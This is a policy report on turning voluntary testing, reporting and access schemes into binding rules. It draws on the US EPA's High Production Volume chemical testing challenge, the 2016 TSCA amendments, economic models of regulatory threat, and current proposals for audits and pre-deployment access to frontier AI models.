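# Turning Voluntary Regulation into Binding Rules: Triggers, Thresholds and Sunset Clauses, from Chemical Testing to AI Model Access

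## Voluntary regimes, binding rules and what lies between

Governments often ask an industry to test its products, report its accidents or open its records before any law requires it. Chemical makers, airlines, drug companies and, most recently, developers of artificial intelligence have all worked under such schemes. Some have stayed voluntary, and legislatures have turned others into law. The practical question for anyone who designs or works under such a scheme is what has to happen before a firm is required to show a regulator what it now shows by choice.

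A voluntary regime is a scheme of testing, reporting or disclosure that a firm may decline or leave without breaking a law. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a collection of research for policymakers, sorts these schemes into unilateral commitments by polluters, agreements negotiated between industry and public authorities, and programmes designed by an agency. A binding rule is a duty set by statute, regulation or order, with a legal penalty for breach. Conversion means replacing all or part of a voluntary regime with a binding rule on the same matter. For example, a legislature can require firms to report accidents but leave testing voluntary.

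Several of the examples below come from AI. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Pre-deployment access lets a government or outside evaluator examine a model before its release. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, their early testing found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Access before release also matters because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can copy them, and a later order cannot undo this.

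A voluntary regime can look strict. In early December 2026 the White House published deadlines that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had accepted, including a 31 December deadline for hiring an outside safety auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies' September accord had set no dates for its commitments. The new dates make it easier to see which companies are late, but the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

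### Forms between choice and law

*Grey–Letter Law* (1997), a report by Australia's Commonwealth Interdepartmental Committee on Quasi-regulation, examines the rules that fall between industry's own rules and statute. It uses the term "quasi-regulation" for rules that government influences businesses to follow without writing them into explicit regulation. A consultant to the government had found more than 30,000 codes, standards and specifications in Australia, some purely private and some mandatory. The consultant also found that government had no formal way to announce that it had adopted one. Small businesses often could not tell which were compulsory.

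Funding conditions fall between voluntary regimes and binding rules. Australian parents could claim childcare assistance only if their child attended a centre that met the standards of a national accreditation scheme. Centres did not have to meet those standards, but any that didn't would have had to rely on parents who could manage without the assistance.

Procurement terms work the same way, with the government as customer. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into their purchases of AI, with the strongest terms for uses such as health and defence. The effect depends on how much a firm sells to government, and a firm with few public customers can ignore the requirements. The Australian Government's *Industry Officer’s Guide* (2019) counts the red tape in procurement and grants as regulation, which seems right for firms that depend on public contracts.

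A safe harbour protects a firm from legal challenge if it follows a named practice. The Australian committee favoured a version called "deemed to comply". Under this version, the law states an outcome, and a business that meets a specified technical standard counts as having achieved it. Any other business may prove compliance in its own way.

Under a comply-or-explain code, a firm may depart from the code if it explains why. The European Commission describes its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for meeting the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. Providers that do not follow the code should explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

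The same page gives an example of pressure that leaves refusal lawful but puts those who refuse at a disadvantage. Providers outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will understand less about how they comply. Courts can exert similar pressure. In a 1995 Australian negligence case, the judge treated a property owner's departure from a voluntary standard on kerb height as a factor against it. The most extreme case is de facto licensing, in which no law requires approval but firms in practice cannot release without it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the term to the US framework of 2026 for testing AI models, although Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes early access under it as voluntary, with no government power to block a launch.

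Some intermediate forms are close to binding law. Under Australian telecommunications law, compliance with industry codes was voluntary, but the regulator could direct any particular company to comply. Critics whom the committee consulted called some of these arrangements "backdoor" regulation because agencies could introduce or amend them without going to Parliament. Some also said that compliance tends to be low when government pushes an industry into a scheme it did not want. Intermediate forms therefore impose some of the burdens of law without parliamentary scrutiny, and they do not reliably achieve the same results.

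### Reporting, testing and access

A regime may include duties to report what happened, to test before sale and to give an outsider access. These duties differ in cost, in what they expose and in how easily anyone can check compliance.

Reporting is usually the least burdensome duty, because the firm already has the facts. A report may embarrass a company, but it seldom reveals how a product works. Compliance is hard to check, because an official who receives no reports cannot tell whether nothing happened or the firm failed to report it. American states have begun with this duty for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, as the first to require incident reporting for frontier models, and notes that the law grants no authority over deployment. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover incident reporting,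 according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Testing a product before sale takes staff, equipment and, above all, time, during which the product earns nothing. A firm that runs its own tests can hand over only a summary. Officials can easily confirm that a test report exists, but it is much harder for them to establish whether the test was fair. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI models rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

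Access requirements expose more of a firm's secrets than other requirements do. For a thorough AI audit, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. Costs rise with each level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Establishing that a firm gave access is easier than agreeing on whether it gave enough. The EU code, for example, requires its signatories to give "appropriate" access, which is open to interpretation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often get only limited access, which makes their tests less rigorous.

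Concerns about secrecy can be managed. Companies already show confidential material, under contract, to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to try to break into their computer systems. An AI auditor could read sensitive files on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. Access also makes the other duties easier to check, because an outsider with enough access can repeat a test or read the incident log.

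None of the three duties lets the state stop a sale, which requires a separate power of approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a sequence in which companies first share their own test results, independent bodies then run tests with access to the model, and regulators may eventually decide whether to authorise release. Drafters who do not want to create an approval power should say so in the text, because a firm that hands over a model before launch may be reluctant to release it if a tester objects.

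### Arguments for choice and for compulsion

Speed is the most common argument for leaving a scheme voluntary. Legislatures take time to pass a law and more time to amend it, and the Australian committee thought flexibility especially important where an industry changes so fast that its rules need constant revision. AI is such an industry. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Officials also lack expertise. Companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, and a rule written without it can easily target the wrong thing.

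Voluntary regimes may also encourage candour. An engineer may describe a near miss much more freely to an official who wants to learn from it than to one who can impose a fine. The Australian committee similarly listed a collaborative rather than adversarial relationship among the advantages of quasi-regulation.

Lawmakers can also use voluntary schemes as drafts for binding rules. By December 2025 twelve AI companies had published frontier safety policies, which typically commit a developer to specific protections once a model reaches a specific capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025, since updated) traces their influence on binding rules in the EU, California and New York. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* severely criticises these commitments but acknowledges that the companies invested more in safety than any law required. Londono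 (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the White House accord as a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

The case for binding rules begins with free riders, firms that share the credit for a voluntary scheme while others do the work. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association launched in 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the public blamed all chemical companies for disasters such as the Union Carbide accident that killed thousands at Bhopal, India. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, whose codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Members graded their own progress without any required outside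 verification, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

Poor performers may join a voluntary scheme to hide among better performers, and members may adopt the code on paper without making the effort to follow it. King and Lenox concluded that such opportunism can overcome pressures such as shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice, and that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which drew on a wider set of cases, judged the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. Some programmes do work, but goodwill alone is seldom enough: the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* attributes their success to pressure from campaign groups or the threat of law, and to impartial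 checks on compliance.

Selective disclosure is a second reason to make rules binding. Firms that choose what to disclose tend to report favorable results, and outsiders cannot correct for results they have never seen.

Firms can also withdraw, and competition gives them a reason to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause developing its models if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited collective action problems, since a company that pauses alone bears all the resulting losses while its rivals carry on. Brundage and colleagues see the same difficulty in auditing, where if only some developers take part, the careful ones who pay for audits are at a disadvantage and the public remains exposed to the weakest firms.

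The arguments for voluntary regimes based on speed and expertise are strongest early, when nobody yet knows what a good rule would contain, and they weaken as practice settles. The argument from candour does not weaken in the same way, but it applies mainly to reporting, where officials depend on what firms choose to tell them. Free riding does the most damage to testing and access, which are expensive. Making a whole scheme either voluntary or binding is therefore likely to be wrong for part of it.

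### The decisions in a conversion

Anyone drafting a conversion faces seven decisions. The order below is the practical one, since each answer narrows the next.

1. Is the voluntary stage failing? The Australian committee would have made a code mandatory only if four conditions all held: significant harm to a substantial group (or a social goal of similar weight), systemic trouble with enforcement, defects in the existing regime that nobody could remedy, and proof that lighter options did not work. The first codes in line covered franchising and petrol retailing, where disputes recur and evidence piles up. The test suits rare, catastrophic harms badly, because the first clear proof of failure may be the catastrophe. For problems of high risk and high impact the committee's general guidance pointed to statute, and the ALRC's *Factors in determining regulatory form*, from Australia's law reform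 commission, cites later official guidance to similar effect.

2. What triggers the change? A trigger is the event, date, measured shortfall or outside decision that sets a conversion off. Legislators can choose it in advance or leave it to the next scandal.

3. Who is covered? This calls for a threshold, a measurable line such as tonnage, revenue or computing power above which a duty applies. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by capability, which tracks risk more closely than computing power or spending does. The drawback is that their line moves whenever a rival releases something better, whereas a firm can read its own computing bill in advance.

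4. From when does the duty apply? Firms need time to build systems for compliance, and small firms may need more of it than large ones.

5. How will officials enforce it? Somebody has to check, and somebody has to be able to punish. The Australian committee found that administrators of voluntary codes had backed away from sanctions when members threatened to sue. A statute can supply injunctions, damages and refunds.

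6. What stays voluntary? Industry codes often describe best practice, and a legislature that copies one wholesale turns an aspiration into a legal minimum. New South Wales required the surfaces under childcare centres' playground equipment to meet a technical standard written for engineers. According to the childcare industry, the regulator then demanded certificates of compliance that centres did not know how to obtain. The committee's advice was to make compulsory only those parts of a standard that the purpose of the law requires.

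7. When does it expire? A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, a threshold or test method chosen in the first year can outlive the technology it was meant for.

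## Measuring what a voluntary programme delivered: US chemical testing

To judge whether a voluntary regime is failing, officials need to know what firms promised and how much they delivered. The High Production Volume Challenge, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1998, left an unusually full record of both. EPA asked chemical companies to publish basic hazard data on chemicals that the country made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. Companies volunteered to do this for 88% of the eligible chemicals. By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, they had finished the work on 44%.

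### Why the agency asked instead of ordering

In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing adequate data on their chemicals, but the Act did not make testing routine. Some 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed there without any assessment of their risks. To make a company test one of them, EPA had to issue a rule. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the formal findings EPA had to make first. EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and people or the environment might have substantial exposure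 to it.

EPA needed evidence of a chemical's risk to require testing, but the best evidence of risk comes from testing. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, calls this a Catch-22. Denison was a scientist at Environmental Defense, a campaign group, and his report is a detailed count of what the Challenge delivered. EPA could rely on evidence of exposure instead, but it then had to estimate how many people came into contact with a chemical, by what route, in what amount and for how long, usually without measurements. According to GAO, a test rule took between 2 and 10 years to finish, and a court could strike it down if it lacked substantial evidence. By 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

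From 1979 EPA also negotiated voluntary agreements under which companies tested particular chemicals. In 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that EPA could not use such agreements in place of rules for chemicals that a committee of federal agencies had designated for testing. The court reasoned that by accepting an agreement EPA had shown that it thought testing necessary, and that the Act then required it either to start making a rule or to publish its reasons for not doing so. In 1986 EPA moved to consent agreements that it considers enforceable. By 2005 these covered about 60 chemicals, though they bound only the companies that signed. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026), the agreements eased the problem only for a time. Anyone designing a voluntary scheme alongside an existing statute should check that the statute allows it.

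By 1998, EPA had looked for public data on 2,863 high-volume chemicals, covering six basic properties that countries had agreed were necessary for a first screening. It found data on all six properties for only 7% of the chemicals, and no data on any of them for 43%.

### What companies signed up to

EPA set up the Challenge with Environmental Defense, the American Petroleum Institute and the American Chemistry Council, the trade association behind Responsible Care (Black, 2005, *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*). Environmental Defense was therefore grading a programme it had helped to found.

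A company, or a group of companies sharing the cost, sponsored a chemical and submitted a summary of the existing studies, with a test plan for filling the gaps. EPA and the public had 120 days to comment, and EPA asked sponsors not to test until that period closed. After any tests, the sponsor submitted a final data set. These were due by the end of 2004, and EPA was to make everything public by the end of 2005.

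A test plan did not have to include new tests. Sponsors could fill a gap with an unpublished study, a computer estimate based on the chemical's structure, or results from a similar chemical. The data covered mainly short-term toxicity and harm to aquatic life, which is enough to decide which chemicals deserve a closer look but too little for a full assessment of hazard.

Companies could instead work through a parallel international programme under the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In that programme, a government reviewed each draft report before other member countries discussed it, and companies did not have to publish a test plan for comment. EPA held these companies to the same 2004 deadline.

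EPA said it would require testing of any chemical that nobody sponsored. But it could do so only through the slow rulemaking that had led it to ask for volunteers.

### Participation and delivery

Participation is the share of eligible firms or products that someone has signed up. It is the easiest measure to collect and the one a scheme's supporters tend to quote first. Delivery is the share for which the promised work has arrived, and it needs to be counted separately at each stage.

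The original list contained 2,782 chemicals. EPA exempted or removed 425, mostly because companies no longer made them in large volumes, and OECD governments were already handling another 193. That left 2,164 chemicals for industry to sponsor. The counts below are Denison's, each shown as a share of the 2,164.

| Stage reached by July 2007 | Chemicals | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for sponsorship | 2,164 | 100% |
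| Sponsored | 1,899 | 88% |
| First submission made | 1,515 | 70% |
| Final data set or agreed report | 959 | 44% |

The 265 chemicals without a sponsor, which Denison calls orphans, made up about 10% of the original list. Just over a fifth of the sponsored chemicals had no first submission. Of those with a first submission, more than a third still had no final data. The 44% figure is generous, because Denison counted a data set as final whenever the sponsor said it was complete, and EPA had barely begun to check.

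By 2007, industry had taken on nearly nine in ten of the Challenge's chemicals. Denison reports that the American Chemistry Council repeatedly claimed the programme was finished and had supplied complete data for more than 2,200 chemicals. That figure probably came from the number of chemicals with a sponsor, which was 2,272, including 373 from outside the original list. Only 1,195 had final data, so using commitments to measure results would have overstated them by almost a factor of two.

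Interim milestones can also mislead. Companies working directly with EPA had made first submissions for 97% of their chemicals, compared with 52% for those using the international route. At the final stage, the gap narrowed to 54% against 45%. Judged by first submissions alone, the direct route would have looked nearly complete. But a first submission mostly involved gathering existing information and writing a plan, which took much less work than carrying the plan out.

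The list also went out of date, because it was based on production in 1990 and by 2002 several hundred more chemicals had passed the million-pound line. In 2005 industry associations announced their own extension to cover 574 of these. By July 2007 companies had sponsored 231, or 40%, and none of the promised data were yet public. EPA looked at 286 chemicals that had first reached high volume in 2002 and found no public data on the basic properties for 58%, worse than the 43% that had prompted the Challenge. Participation therefore needs to be measured against a regularly updated list, because otherwise a scheme can approach 100% participation while covering a shrinking share of the market.

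### Quality

The number of submissions does not measure their quality. In the Challenge, sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data points. They planned to supply 50–60% from existing experiments, more than half of them unpublished, and to estimate the remaining 30–40%.

Estimates save money and spare laboratory animals, and EPA had encouraged them. But the company that would pay for a test also proposed whether it was needed. Denison warns against a double standard in which a company accepts an estimate that clears its chemical but commissions a real test when the estimate suggests harm. He proposes requiring companies to report every result from every method they tried. Test developers in any field could adopt that rule with little effort.

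For 83% of the first submissions they reviewed, EPA or Environmental Defense thought more testing was needed or might be. They also disputed nearly half of the proposals to treat a group of chemicals as similar enough to share data. Environmental Defense graded each submission, and the average grade fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. Companies may have started with the chemicals they knew best, which would explain some of the fall.

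These figures describe first submissions, and many sponsors made corrections afterwards. In 2007 there was little evidence on final data. EPA had drafted five hazard assessments from data sets that their sponsors called final, and it found gaps in at least two of them. Five is too few to generalise from, but the gaps show why a sponsor's word alone should not be accepted as proof that a data set is complete.

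### The companies that stayed out

Free riding was a problem in the Challenge too. Black reports that some American manufacturers would supply data only if foreign competitors selling the same chemical in the United States shared the expense, which the competitors would not do. A test rule would have solved this, because it binds everyone who makes or imports the chemical.

EPA proposed its first test rule for orphan chemicals in December 2000, covering 37 chemicals. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered 17, and EPA then dropped one more. In July 2007, 16 of the 265 orphans, or 6%, were under a test rule. The agency hoped to propose a second rule in 2008 for about 40 others, which would still have left more than 200 not covered by either rule.

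In August 2006 EPA took an intermediate step. Using its separate power to collect information companies already held, it ordered makers of 243 orphan chemicals to hand over unpublished safety studies and figures on production and exposure. It later withdrew 35 chemicals from the order. EPA hoped the information would give it the findings it needed before it could require tests. Industry representatives had recommended this two-step approach to GAO, while EPA officials had complained to GAO that it was slow and costly.

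A useful audit therefore measures how many non-participants have faced any consequence, and how long it took. In this case, 6% of them faced one, after more than five years of rulemaking. Companies had little reason to worry about what would happen if they didn't volunteer, or didn't finish what they had started.

### Outside verification

The Challenge was more open than most voluntary schemes. Anyone could read a submission and comment on it, which Denison thinks added greatly to the programme's credibility. Few people commented, however, and the only regular reviewers apart from EPA were Environmental Defense and a coalition of animal protection groups. Sponsors had no legal obligation to act on comments and often did not answer them in writing.

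EPA reviewed more than 90% of first submissions but later fell behind. As of March 2005, it had commented on only 8 of the 61 submissions whose comment period had closed. The public database also opened late, in April 2006, after the programme should have ended. A year later it held data on 873 chemicals, sometimes with different units for the same measurement.

Neither industry nor EPA kept a running public count of progress. Industry abandoned an online tracking system it had promised, and EPA issued only two status reports, in 2001 and 2004. Environmental Defense eventually built its own spreadsheet and updated it 17 times in three years. Without it, outsiders could not easily have checked the trade association's claim that 2,200 chemicals were complete. A scheme should settle at the start who will publish the count, and that should be someone other than the firms being measured.

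### Was the Challenge a success?

EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that the early results were promising. Charles Auer, who ran the agency's toxics office, told Black that the data would help it set priorities among chemicals, and he called the orphans "unfinished business". Michael Walls of the American Chemistry Council said the programme ensured that EPA had enough information for current decisions on managing risk. By 2007, according to Denison, the association was also arguing that the data gaps had never been real, because companies had held the data all along. Sponsors did produce many unpublished studies, which gives this argument some support, but those studies accounted for only about a third of the required data, and reviewers often doubted their quality.

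Environmental Defense gave the chemical industry a D overall and EPA a C-. Industry earned a B+ for sponsorship and an F for final submissions, while EPA received a D for its handling of orphans. The grades follow an American school scale, where anything under 60% fails, so they hold the programme strictly to its own promises. That seems fair, since companies had accepted public credit for those promises.

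The Challenge still did well compared with existing law. In nine years it produced some form of final data for 959 chemicals on the original list, while about thirty years of powers to require testing had produced tests on roughly 200. This comparison somewhat overstates the Challenge's advantage, because a test rule leads to new experiments, while most of the Challenge's data came from files and estimates. But even Denison, its harshest critic, acknowledged that it was making basic data public for more chemicals, and faster, than any earlier effort.

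If Congress had ended the voluntary programme and relied on the 1976 Act, the public would have learned less. The audit pointed to two new powers EPA needed, one to quickly reach companies that had not volunteered and another to hold volunteers to their deadlines.

### From the Challenge to the 2016 Act

GAO recommended in 2005 that Congress let EPA require tests based on a chemical's production volume and the need for data, without a separate finding on risk or exposure. That summer Senators Frank Lautenberg and James Jeffords introduced a bill to give EPA a similar power. Environmental Defense supported it. The American Chemistry Council opposed it, saying it duplicated powers EPA already had, and EPA took no position. Congress did not amend the Act until 2016, eighteen years after the Challenge began.

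The Challenge may have contributed to the delay. An association can answer proposals for a law by pointing to thousands of volunteered chemicals, particularly while final data are still arriving and it is too early to call the programme a failure. In late 2005 GAO's lead analyst would not say whether the programme was working, because industry had not delivered everything it had promised.

Other pressures eventually strengthened the case for legislation. The House committee's report on the 2016 legislation cited concern about the pace of EPA's work and its ability to use its powers. States had been passing their own chemical laws, which gave manufacturers a reason to want one national standard. Europe's chemicals law, REACH, was also going to require safety data from American exporters. Industry representatives had told GAO in 2005 that they would not object to sending EPA the same information,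 since the extra cost would be small.

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act let EPA require testing by order, without the proposal and public comment that a rule needs. In a case about one such order, the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, explained that the new authority applies whenever EPA needs information to carry out a risk evaluation. EPA can also use it when reviewing a new chemical, among other purposes. For these uses, the agency no longer has to find a risk before asking for the data.

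For test orders outside those listed purposes, Congress kept the requirement that EPA first make a finding about the chemical. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, the agency must find either a possible unreasonable risk or substantial production together with substantial exposure, so large production volume alone is still not enough.

The 2016 Act also set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market. For new chemicals, it required EPA to reach a formal decision before a company could begin manufacturing. Under the original Act, a company could start 90 days after giving notice unless EPA intervened.

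The 2016 Act does not require every company whose chemical passes a million pounds a year to supply the basic data set that the Challenge requested. EPA has to choose a chemical, justify an order and issue it, so the amount of testing depends on how much the agency can manage.

### What the new powers have produced

EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contains only 15 chemicals. The first order came in March 2020, almost four years after the Act, and nine chemicals followed in January 2021. Five of the 15 are PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that EPA is testing by category. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the agency had forecast about 14 orders a year for 2024 to 2026, so its total over a decade roughly matches its forecast for one year. EPA compelled testing of more chemicals per year under the old rulemaking procedure, roughly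 six a year up to 2005.

Orders do work faster once EPA has issued them. In one PFAS case, EPA required results from all but one of the first-round tests within a year. Orders can also bring out data that companies or others already hold. For two flame-retardant chemicals, EPA accepted existing information in place of some of the tests it had ordered.

Preparing an order is still complex and resource-intensive, according to EPA, and the courts have added to the work. JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order* reports that in July 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Vinyl Institute, a trade group, against an order to test the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane. EPA had relied partly on evidence it had not made public, and the court would not count that evidence. EPA therefore needs a fuller public record, which restores some of the burden that Congress removed from the start of the process.

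Industry also objects to what the orders require. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026) describes complaints from an affiliated firm that manages testing for groups of companies. The firm said that the January 2021 orders all specified a hand-wipe method that nobody had validated for the purpose, using equipment that was unsuitable or not commercially available. The firm represents companies that would like fewer and cheaper orders, but its complaint is specific enough to take seriously. An agency that orders a test has to specify a suitable method, whereas under the Challenge it could let the sponsor propose one and then comment. By July 2026, the first known lawsuit over a test order since the 2024 ruling was on hold.

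The wider programme has struggled for similar reasons. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA completed the first step on time for its initial ten evaluations of existing chemicals, but then missed all but one of the later deadlines. Of the new-chemical reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022, EPA typically finished less than 10% within the 90-day limit. EPA mainly blamed a shortage of resources. GAO agreed that staffing was a problem but also faulted the agency's planning. A March 2021 assessment of missing skills was already out of date, and EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping staff.

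The position in 2026 is no better. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA had issued no test order since October 2024 and was unlikely to issue more until it had reviewed company studies due in May 2027. The agency was planning to cut about 61 full-time posts from its work under the Act. A court-approved settlement required it to finish eleven risk evaluations in 2026, but it had finished only one by mid-year. Outside groups can sue EPA for missing a statutory deadline, whereas nobody could sue a sponsor for being late under the Challenge, but a court order doesn't give the agency the staff it needs to do the work.

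Two expiry dates in the 2016 Act have now arrived. Companies' claims to keep information secret lapse after ten years unless the companies justify them again, and the first began to lapse in June 2026. GAO had recommended a similar limit in 2005. EPA's authority to charge fees was also due to end, on 30 September 2026, unless Congress renewed it. The fee for one evaluation is nearly $4.3 million, but the first half is due only after EPA publishes the evaluation's final scope. EPA was late with the scopes for five chemicals, so it could not collect those fees before the expiry date.

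Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September extended the fee authority. A longer renewal was still pending in mid-November. Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might pass one because fees bring in revenue, but was unlikely to make larger changes to the Act.

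## When the threat of law is enough

A chemical company that stayed out of the High Production Volume Challenge ran little risk of a test rule, yet companies signed up for most of the eligible chemicals. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) group the reasons economists have proposed for why firms volunteer into marketing to customers who prefer clean producers, pressure from regulators, pressure from campaign groups, and features of the firm itself, such as its size and finances. Governments have the most control over regulatory threat, which is firms' expectation that a binding rule will follow if voluntary action falls short.

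### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain over an agreement, knowing that the legislature may act if they fail to reach one. The firm accepts a voluntary burden if

C ≤ p × L

where C is the cost of the agreement, L is the firm's cost under the law, and p is the probability of the law if there is no agreement.

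Suppose a firm faces a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it $10 million. Refusing a voluntary agreement would cost it $4 million on average, so it will accept any agreement that costs up to that amount. If the chance of the rule falls to 10%, the firm will accept only agreements that cost up to $1 million. A firm that had agreed to spend $3 million would now save $2 million on average by withdrawing, even though the pollution and the cost of cleaning it up have not changed.

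The regulator makes a similar calculation. Agreements can be cheaper than laws because they let firms choose their own methods. Suppose the law would cut 100 tonnes of pollution at $100,000 a tonne, while a firm free to choose its method would pay $50,000 a tonne. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the firm would agree to cut up to 80 tonnes, while a regulator that holds out for the law can expect 40 tonnes on average. Any figure between 40 and 80 tonnes suits both sides, and where they settle depends on their bargaining power. If the chance falls to 10%, the range shrinks to between 10 and 20 tonnes. The regulator still does better by signing, so a government can have good reason to defend an agreement that delivers a fifth of what the law would. In Segerson and Miceli's model, whether such agreements are good or bad for environmental protection depends on the strength of the threat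 and on who has the bargaining power.

The simple formula assumes that signing removes the threat of a law, but a legislature cannot bind its successors. If the chance of a law only falls from 40% to 25%, signing is worth $1.5 million to the firm instead of $4 million. For the same reason, firms have little reason to volunteer when a law looks certain, beyond a head start on compliance. Officials need firms to believe that a law will follow if the scheme fails but not if it works.

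Governments usually threaten a whole industry, which brings back the problem of free riders. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled firms that face an emissions tax unless their industry meets a target. They found that some of the firms still have an incentive to take part. If the participating group is only just large enough to meet the target, any member that leaves triggers the tax for every firm, including itself. Firms outside the group avoid both the tax and the work of cutting emissions. This arrangement suits harms that add up across firms, such as emissions, much better than cases where one careless firm can cause a disaster alone.

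### Volunteering just enough

Firms may also act before anyone has made a threat. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because campaigning for a law takes time and money, firms can make a campaign not worthwhile by giving the public part of what it wants in advance.

Suppose a law would be worth $6 million to the people a factory harms, and a successful campaign for it would cost them $2 million. They would gain $4 million by campaigning. If the factory's owner first volunteers improvements worth slightly more than $4 million to them, the law would add less than $2 million, so they don't campaign. They end up slightly better off than if they had, and the owner avoids a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which such self-regulation benefits everyone, once the costs of political action are included.

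If campaigning costs $5 million instead, improvements worth little more than $1 million are enough to prevent it. The people affected end up no worse off than if they had campaigned, but much worse off than under a law that an agency proposed on its own initiative. They also lose out if they cannot check what the firm delivers, or if the firm stops making the improvements once the campaigners have disbanded. People who had no part in the decision to campaign, such as those living downstream, may get nothing. Preemptive volunteering is therefore least needed, but serves the public best, when the people at risk are organised and well informed.

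Lyon (2000), by contrast, suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that schemes offering firms modest technical help and good publicity may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case, the existence of a voluntary programme suggests that there is no threat behind it.

### Two American programmes

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme without sanctions, changed what plants released. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. For each year, they predicted each facility's toxicity-weighted emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.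 The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the facilities.

Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other firms, and polluted more for their size and sector. They also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the estimated effect of membership on improvement was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement, and only tentative evidence that it slowed it down.

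Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to change non-members, by drawing outside attention to them. Lenox credits the long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied in the same article that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification.

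EPA launched its 33/50 programme in 1991 to reduce the amount of 17 priority chemicals that companies released or transferred. It aimed for a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. EPA wrote to about 8,100 companies in five waves. Roughly 1,300 of them made a clear commitment, and these accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. EPA set no targets for individual firms and no penalty for dropping out. It rewarded participants with certificates and mentions in its annual reports. By EPA's account, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. The 1988 baseline helped, because cuts that companies had made in the three years before the programme began also counted.

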